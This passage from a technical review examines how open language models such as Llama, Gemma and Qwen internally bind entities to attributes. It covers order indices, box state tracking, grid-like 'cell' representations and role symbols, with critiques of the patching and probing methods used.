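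Lee and colleagues found direct evidence that Llama-3.1-8B has an order index in its queries. They projected the queries and keys of several heads onto the two or three dimensions in which they match by order. Both formed clusters for first, second, third and so on, and the query clusters lined up with the key clusters. They used lists without any changes, chose their heads differently and edited only keys, so the two experiments don't contradict each other outright. Still, the result makes it less plausible that Llama binds mainly through its keys.

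The contrast may also have a technical cause. In all these models, neighboring heads share keys, with two heads per key in the Gemma models, three in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Oh and Demberg's formulas give each head its own key. If they applied their edits to the shared keys, the edits moved some keys more than once. Judging by their list of heads, this would affect 9 of the 25 Group B heads in Llama-3.1-8B but only 2 of 17 in Gemma-2-9B. Key edits would then look too strong in Llama, and a single query edit could not cancel them. Editing one head at a time would show whether this matters.

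Llama-3.2-3B provides the strongest evidence of a real difference between Gemma and Llama, since its combined edit stays well above the random control on both measures. The model gets only 71% of the answers right, but its errors don't explain the results, which hardly changed when Oh and Demberg kept only the prompts it answered correctly. Even so, a difference between one small Llama and one Gemma doesn't show that the two families differ.

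Individual models vary a great deal on tasks like this. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The latter two have similar designs and training data, though OLMoE uses only some of its weights for each token. On the task about John and Mary, switching off the heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. Xu also tested three other tasks, including one about who lives in which city. No two combinations of model and task shared both the same most important type of head and a similar effect. Oh and Demberg tested two models per family with one prompt template, so their data can't separate a family trait from this kind of variation.

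### Step by step or all at once

Tang and colleagues asked a closely related question about longer sequences of changes. Their prompts describe seven boxes, give up to 12 instructions to add, remove or move an object, and end with "Box 1 contains the". They studied CodeLlama-13B (a Llama 2 model trained further on code), Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

To test whether a model keeps track of all the boxes, they trained two sets of linear probes on the activation at the final "the". The first set predicted where each object was, and the second predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set's accuracy in CodeLlama stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%), while the second set's came close to 90% (chance is about 50%). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

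The model might still have updated each box's contents as it read and stored the result in its representations of the passage. Tang and colleagues therefore also trained probes at the box label in each instruction to read what that box contained at that point.

| Probe | Objects in the box that it found | Share of its "present" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, at the instruction | 29% | 13% |
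| Llama-3.1-70B, at the instruction | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, at the final "the" | 63% | 57% |

The contents of a box are much easier to read once the model has identified which box matters. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models then gather the relevant facts in parallel at the end of the prompt. If the models instead worked through the changes one after another in successive layers, probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers and probes for the final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order.

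These negative results come from linear probes, which can miss information that a model stores in another form or spreads over several tokens. The prompts also contained no worked examples. Without them, Llama-3.1-70B named exactly the right contents after one relevant change in only 28.8% of cases, compared with 91.3% with two examples. A model may not track the boxes if it hasn't recognized the task. Repeating the probes with worked examples would be a stronger test.

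### Where the two studies agree

Both studies include Gemma and Llama, and both find that the model leaves objects at their original mention and does most of the processing when the question comes. The studies used different methods (patching and probing) and tested different changes. Oh and Demberg used instruction-tuned models, while Tang and colleagues used mostly base models. These differences make their agreement stronger evidence than either result alone.

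The models seem to prepare part of the update before the question, without storing the complete new state. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) replaced some of the internal states that models had computed for one object-tracking history with those from another. This shifted the state that the models tracked, which suggests that they had already stored some of it in the history. Oh and Demberg's change at the period also had some effect.

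If the old bindings stay in place, they should interfere with recalling the new ones. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave models lists that repeatedly assigned new values to the same categories, then asked for the latest value. Across 39 models, average accuracy fell from 94% when each category had three values to 3% when it had 300. In 56% of the errors, the model gave an earlier value from the right category. We would expect this if the model has to choose among bindings that are all still available, but the study measured only the models' answers, not their internal activations.

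Gathering facts in parallel isn't enough when the order of changes matters. If the rabbit starts in R, the sock in S and the toy in T, swapping R with S and then S with T leaves the sock in R, while doing the swaps in the opposite order leaves the toy there. A model that only collected the two swaps, without their order, couldn't tell these cases apart. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that models trained or fine-tuned on long series of swaps learn to combine them. The models used either a procedure resembling an *associative scan*, which merges neighboring steps into larger ones, or a shortcut that narrows down the possible outcomes before applying the scan.

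Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models needed this less because the instructions name the objects that move. The swaps in Oh and Demberg's prompts don't name the objects, so they are the harder test, but only one swap ever affects the answer. Testing two swaps that both involve the box in the question would show whether Gemma and Llama apply the redirection twice, and in the right order.

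### Adding and removing objects

Adding an object resembles ordinary binding. Tang and colleagues compared the circuit of heads that retrieves a box's original object with the circuit that retrieves an object the text adds later. In CodeLlama, the two circuits overlapped considerably in the heads that act at the end of the prompt but little in those that act in the passage. The passage heads still did the same job, since one set could replace the other. Both circuits also sent the order index through the same subspaces.

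Gemma-2-2B's results were broadly similar to CodeLlama's, except that one middle group of heads was not interchangeable. Both models usually failed to name both objects, so the circuits explain only the first object in the answer. CodeLlama got the full contents right in 19% of cases and Gemma in 1%.

The model handles removal differently, by marking the removed object with a tag that lowers its score whichever box it is in. Probes could read the tag at both the object and the box label in the instruction. Erasing it at the object brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the label had no effect. Ignoring the box works in the standard dataset because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted where this shortcut would fail and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out.

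| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag repaired 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. It repaired fewer in the third, where the model also has to get the order of the instructions right.

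Most of the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models that Tang and colleagues tested showed the same sign of treating an object as removed regardless of the box. An object removed from another box fell further in the model's ranking of possible answers than objects that had not been moved. For Qwen and Mistral, they measured only these rankings, so it is unknown whether a tag at the object also causes the drop in those models.

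## What happens when one entity or one token has several bindings?

In most of the experiments so far, each person or box had one attribute, so one tag per pair was enough. That doesn't work for "Brad was born in Paris and lives in Houston. Gary was born in Austin and lives in Berlin." If Brad and both his cities share a tag, a question about where Brad lives matches Paris as well as Houston. If each fact has its own tag, Brad needs two, and the tags alone don't determine which one to use. Either way, the model has to represent the difference between being born in a city and living there. Feng and Steinhardt's passages about names, countries and hobbies avoided this problem because one of the three was the same for everybody.

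The opposite case, where one token is bound to several entities, is harder. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the model has to link "food" to Alice as what she prepares and to Bob as what he consumes.

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models seem to handle a person with several attributes through an extension of the 2023 binding ID scheme that adds another term to the sum. But a plain sum can't represent a word bound to two entities, and open models often get sentences with such words wrong.

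### A grid of cities

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui proposed that Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B give each attribute two indices, one for its entity and one for its relation. This extends the single order index they described in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*.

Each of their texts has three entities and four relations, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts as short stories. Each of the five domains has 1,000 stories. One story about cities contains these facts, numbered from one.

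| | 1. Born in | 2. Lives in | 3. Loves | 4. Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| 2. Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| 3. James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

The researchers recorded the activation at each city in layer 15 and labeled it with its row and column, so Berlin is (2, 2). Then they used *partial least squares* regression (PLS) to look for directions that predict these labels. PCA looks only at the activations, but PLS also looks at the labels. If the rows of $H$ are the activations and the rows of $Y$ are the labels, its first direction $w$ solves

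$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert=\lVert c\rVert=1}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hw,\,Yc)$$

and later directions do the same with what remains. In both models, a handful of directions predicted the row and column almost perfectly. Plotted along the first two, the attributes formed a grid, with entities ordered along one direction and relations along the other. The researchers call each place in the grid a *cell*.

The grid looks neat partly because of the method. The corners of a tetrahedron, such as the one Zhou found in Qwen2.5-7B, have no natural order, so a linear map can fit them to any four numbers, whether 1, 2, 3, 4 or 3, 1, 4, 2. Dai and colleagues also tried labels such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 1, 5, 30, 100, which PLS predicted nearly as well, and they conclude that the activations preserve order. But unordered corners would fit those labels too. Scrambled labels would be a better test, because they should fit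 worse if the activations follow the order.

### Does the grid encode order or meaning?

In the basic texts, the birthplace always comes first and the home second. Each column number therefore always goes with the same relation, so a direction that separates "born in" from "lives in" would look like an order index.

The researchers shuffled the facts about the second and third entities, and in another version left some of them out. Projections learned from the altered texts still predicted the indices in the originals, and vice versa, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect prediction). So the column number isn't simply a city's place among the facts about one person. The indices also remained readable in 13 other arrangements, in which different people had different subsets of the four relations. But the relations first appear in the same order in all of these texts, so the column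 number could still represent either "the second relation introduced" or "lives in".

Another test varied how many of Bob's jobs were described favorably. In one text, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In other versions, the change from favorable to unfavorable came after the first job or after the third. The researchers projected the jobs into the subspace they had learned from the main texts and compared their directions. In both models, jobs with similar relations to Bob had similar coordinates, and the line between favorable and unfavorable jobs moved when the change came earlier or later in the text. If the subspace encoded only order, the line should have stayed in place.

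The subspace therefore seems to encode some meaning, though possibly only distinctions as coarse as liking or disliking a job. Mentioning the home before the birthplace in half of the stories could separate the effect of order from that of meaning.

### Moving an attribute between cells

To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by example, such as "given like Brad to Houston, Gary to?", where the right answer is Berlin. A question with "living in" would have let the models match that phrase to the same phrase in the story.

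They then edited the activation of the answer in the story:

$$h^* = h + \alpha W^\top (p - Wh)$$

Here $Wh$ is the city's position in the grid, $p$ is one of 10,000 target points, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. For each point, they measured the logit of the same city (Berlin in this example). Each attribute scored highest when the target was in its own cell, and its score fell smoothly as the target moved away. They conclude that the cell determines which attribute the model retrieves.

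The map is weaker evidence than it looks. When the target is Berlin's own cell, the edit barely changes anything, so Berlin would score highest there even if all the other edits only did damage. (The appendix gives $\alpha$ as −0.4, which would push the activation away from the target, but the peak would still be in the city's own cell.) A better test would be to exchange the cells of Austin and Berlin and check whether the model then says that Gary was born in Berlin. Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions made this kind of exchange.

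As a control, the researchers added a multiple of each activation's grid coordinates back to it, along either the grid directions or random directions. Larger edits along the grid directions greatly reduced accuracy, while edits along random directions had little or no effect. So the models are sensitive to the grid directions in particular.

The edits to the question are more informative because each one should produce a specific new answer. If "Houston" in the question moves from column 2 to column 3, the model should look for a city that Gary loves and answer "Chicago". If "Gary" moves from row 2 to row 3, it should answer "Split". In both models, both kinds of edit lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the predicted one. Similar edits at the last token did the same. The paper reports average logits, so it isn't clear how often the answer changed. Like Zhou's experiments,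 these results show that the model has a pointer that edits can redirect, and here the pointer has two parts, a row and a column.

### Llama and Qwen side by side

The appendices repeat almost every test on Qwen3-8B, with similar results. Both models have the grid, and its signal is clearest in the middle layers and remains after the shuffling. In both, a small set of attention heads helps bring the indices to the last token, and switching those heads off lowers accuracy far more than switching off random ones.

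The differences are minor. On Qwen's map for texts about spouses, children, teachers and bosses, the third person's first relation has no visible cell. The logit curves of several attributes overlap there, and the researchers suggest that two dimensions are too few to separate them. Most of the Qwen results are charts without printed numbers, so readers could easily miss a moderate difference in strength. The paper includes no Gemma or Mistral model.

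In both models, a projection learned in one domain didn't reliably read the indices in another. The researchers therefore shifted the activations from the second domain by the average difference for the same cell:

$$\Delta^{(e,r)} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_1^{(e,r)} - h_2^{(e,r)}\big]$$

This improved the predictions, and they conclude that the domains have a consistent relationship. But the shift makes the average activation in each cell equal to the first domain's average, whatever the second domain looked like:

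$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_2^{(e,r)} + \Delta^{(e,r)}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h_1^{(e,r)}\big]$$

The experimenter also has to know the right cell in order to choose the shift. The paper acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the shift alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the unshifted activation. Using one shift for all the cells would be a fairer test. Feng and Steinhardt's transfer experiment is better evidence for a common code, because vectors from one task restored correct answers in another.

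The grid method did well at reading bindings that the model's own answers get wrong. In Tulu-2-13b, on passages that contradict a gender stereotype, it found the right person 94% of the time, compared with about 83% for the Hessian method. However, the grid method was trained on labeled passages that used the same template. On ordinary documents, its predictions were best when the document resembled the training examples, so it may not generalize far.

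### One person in two roles

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studies texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", in which Beth is both a daughter and a mother. It tests 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 series, with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in 14 settings that include family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions.

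They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with Eve's activations from a second text, about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona, and held the rest of the first text fixed. This is essentially the 2023 factorizability test. If the activations at "Beth" had stored "has mother Alice", Eve's would have stored "has mother Daisy", and the model would have named Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it named Alice.

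It also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol, although the second clause still named Beth as Carol's mother. This is hard to explain if each pair has its own tag, because Eve would then take over the tag that Beth shares with Alice but not the one that Beth shares with Carol.

The answer makes sense if the tag belongs to the person. Suppose the first "Beth" carries the index "second person". When the model reads "Beth" again, it can copy that index from the first mention, much as names in a question do on the lookback account. Carol is then the daughter of the second person, and Eve now has that index. Qin and colleagues call such a tag a *symbol*, and write the activation for a name $n$ in a role with symbol $s$ as

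$$a(n,s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{sym}}(s)$$

This has the same form as the 2023 equation $f_E(e) + b_E(k)$, with a role in place of a pair number. The test used the difference between one name's activations in two roles to swap the roles of two other people. The answers changed as predicted in most settings and models. The experiment with Eve worked in every setting and in every model that could do the task, so additivity is again the less well supported claim.

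Changing the apparent positions of the tokens made little difference. All three 2023 tests therefore now have close counterparts in text-only Gemma and Qwen models, and the results mostly fit the binding-ID account.

Since Beth is both Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, the model could store only that Carol is the second person's daughter, or it could already work out that she is Alice's granddaughter. Qin and colleagues replaced the activations for the end of the text with those from "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", where Carol is Alice's sister. The model generally still answered that Carol was Alice's granddaughter. It therefore seems to store mainly single links and combine them when asked, which resembles what Oh and Demberg found for swapped boxes. In some cases, mostly in family trees, the answers shifted toward the substituted text.

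A last experiment separated the two lookups that Li and Webb describe. The model still answered correctly when information about the names remained only in the keys of the first half of the network and the values of the second half, but not when this arrangement was reversed. This fits a model that first uses a name to find a role and later uses a role to find a name. The researchers then replaced only some of the values at "Alice" with Daisy's. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it named Daisy as Beth's mother. These answers contradict each other, so the model must read the same relation from different stored parts depending on the direction of the question.

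### Two people on one token

When a text has a sentence about Alice and then one about Bob, the activation at the last token of the sentence about Bob also holds information about Alice. Probes can separate the information about each character in Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The test texts describe eight characters in turn, and the probes predict each character's trait from the activations at the periods. In Qwen3-32B, a probe with one set of weights gets 29.7% of the traits right, averaged over all the characters mentioned so far, while a probe with two sets, which learns when to use each, gets 47.0%.

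One set of weights reads the *current-entity slot*, which holds the character the text is describing, and the other reads the *prior-entity slot*, which holds the previous character. The two slots use largely orthogonal directions, so the model can change one with little effect on the other. Further sets of weights help less, mainly by picking up the first character in the list. When a user and an assistant take turns describing characters, Qwen and Llama both still have these two slots, but their additional slots differ.

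The slots have different uses. When the question is who came after Alice, patching Bob's tokens with activations from a list where he follows somebody else makes the model less likely to answer Bob, so the model uses the record of Alice stored in Bob's tokens. It also uses the prior-entity slot to judge whether two neighbors have opposite traits. Adding "the previous person is uncool" at the word "cool" makes the model more likely to report a conflict. This edit works in the MLP layers but not in the keys and values, which suggests that the MLPs compare the slots.

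But the model doesn't use the prior-entity slot to answer whether anyone in the list is tall, or what the tall person's name is. If Alice is tall, changing Alice's tokens changes those answers, while changing Bob's has almost no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens. This is what factorizability requires for ordinary questions about attributes, but factorizability would fail for the question of who came after Alice, because replacing Bob's activations also replaces a record of Alice.

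### Where addition stops working

A harder test gives the same word two bindings. The text is "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model must complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares" by naming the object immediately, so it can't first restate the facts in simpler sentences.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also regularly made mistakes. A score of up to 75% may not mean that a model stored both bindings, because a model that stored one of the two on each object and guessed the other would be right $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 75\%$ of the time. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's name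 can carry its own binding.

Simple addition predicts this failure. In the grid, an attribute's activation would be a sum of its content, an entity term $u$ and a relation term $v$. With two bindings, "food" would hold

$$f(\text{food}) + u(\text{Alice}) + v(\text{prepares}) + u(\text{Bob}) + v(\text{consumes})$$

and "drinks" would hold its own content plus exactly the same four terms. Nothing in either sum links Alice to preparing rather than consuming, so the model would have to guess.

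A person with several attributes doesn't cause this problem, because each attribute is a separate token with one entity term and one relation term. The newer findings extend the additive binding vector to that case. When one token has two bindings, the model must use something other than a plain sum. It could use a single vector for "Alice prepares" that differs from the sum of its parts, keep each person-verb pair in a separate slot, or store one of the bindings on the next token.

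The errors might instead come from the unusual sentence structure of "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Testing a longer object, such as "a bowl of rice", would help separate the two explanations. If the limit is how much information one token can hold, the extra words should make the task easier.

Two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded most consistently. Their answers don't show that they store two bindings on one token, because any of the three solutions above would produce the same answers. To tell the solutions apart, researchers would need access to the activations of a model that passes the test, so that they could change what it stores at "food" without changing what it stores at the next token.
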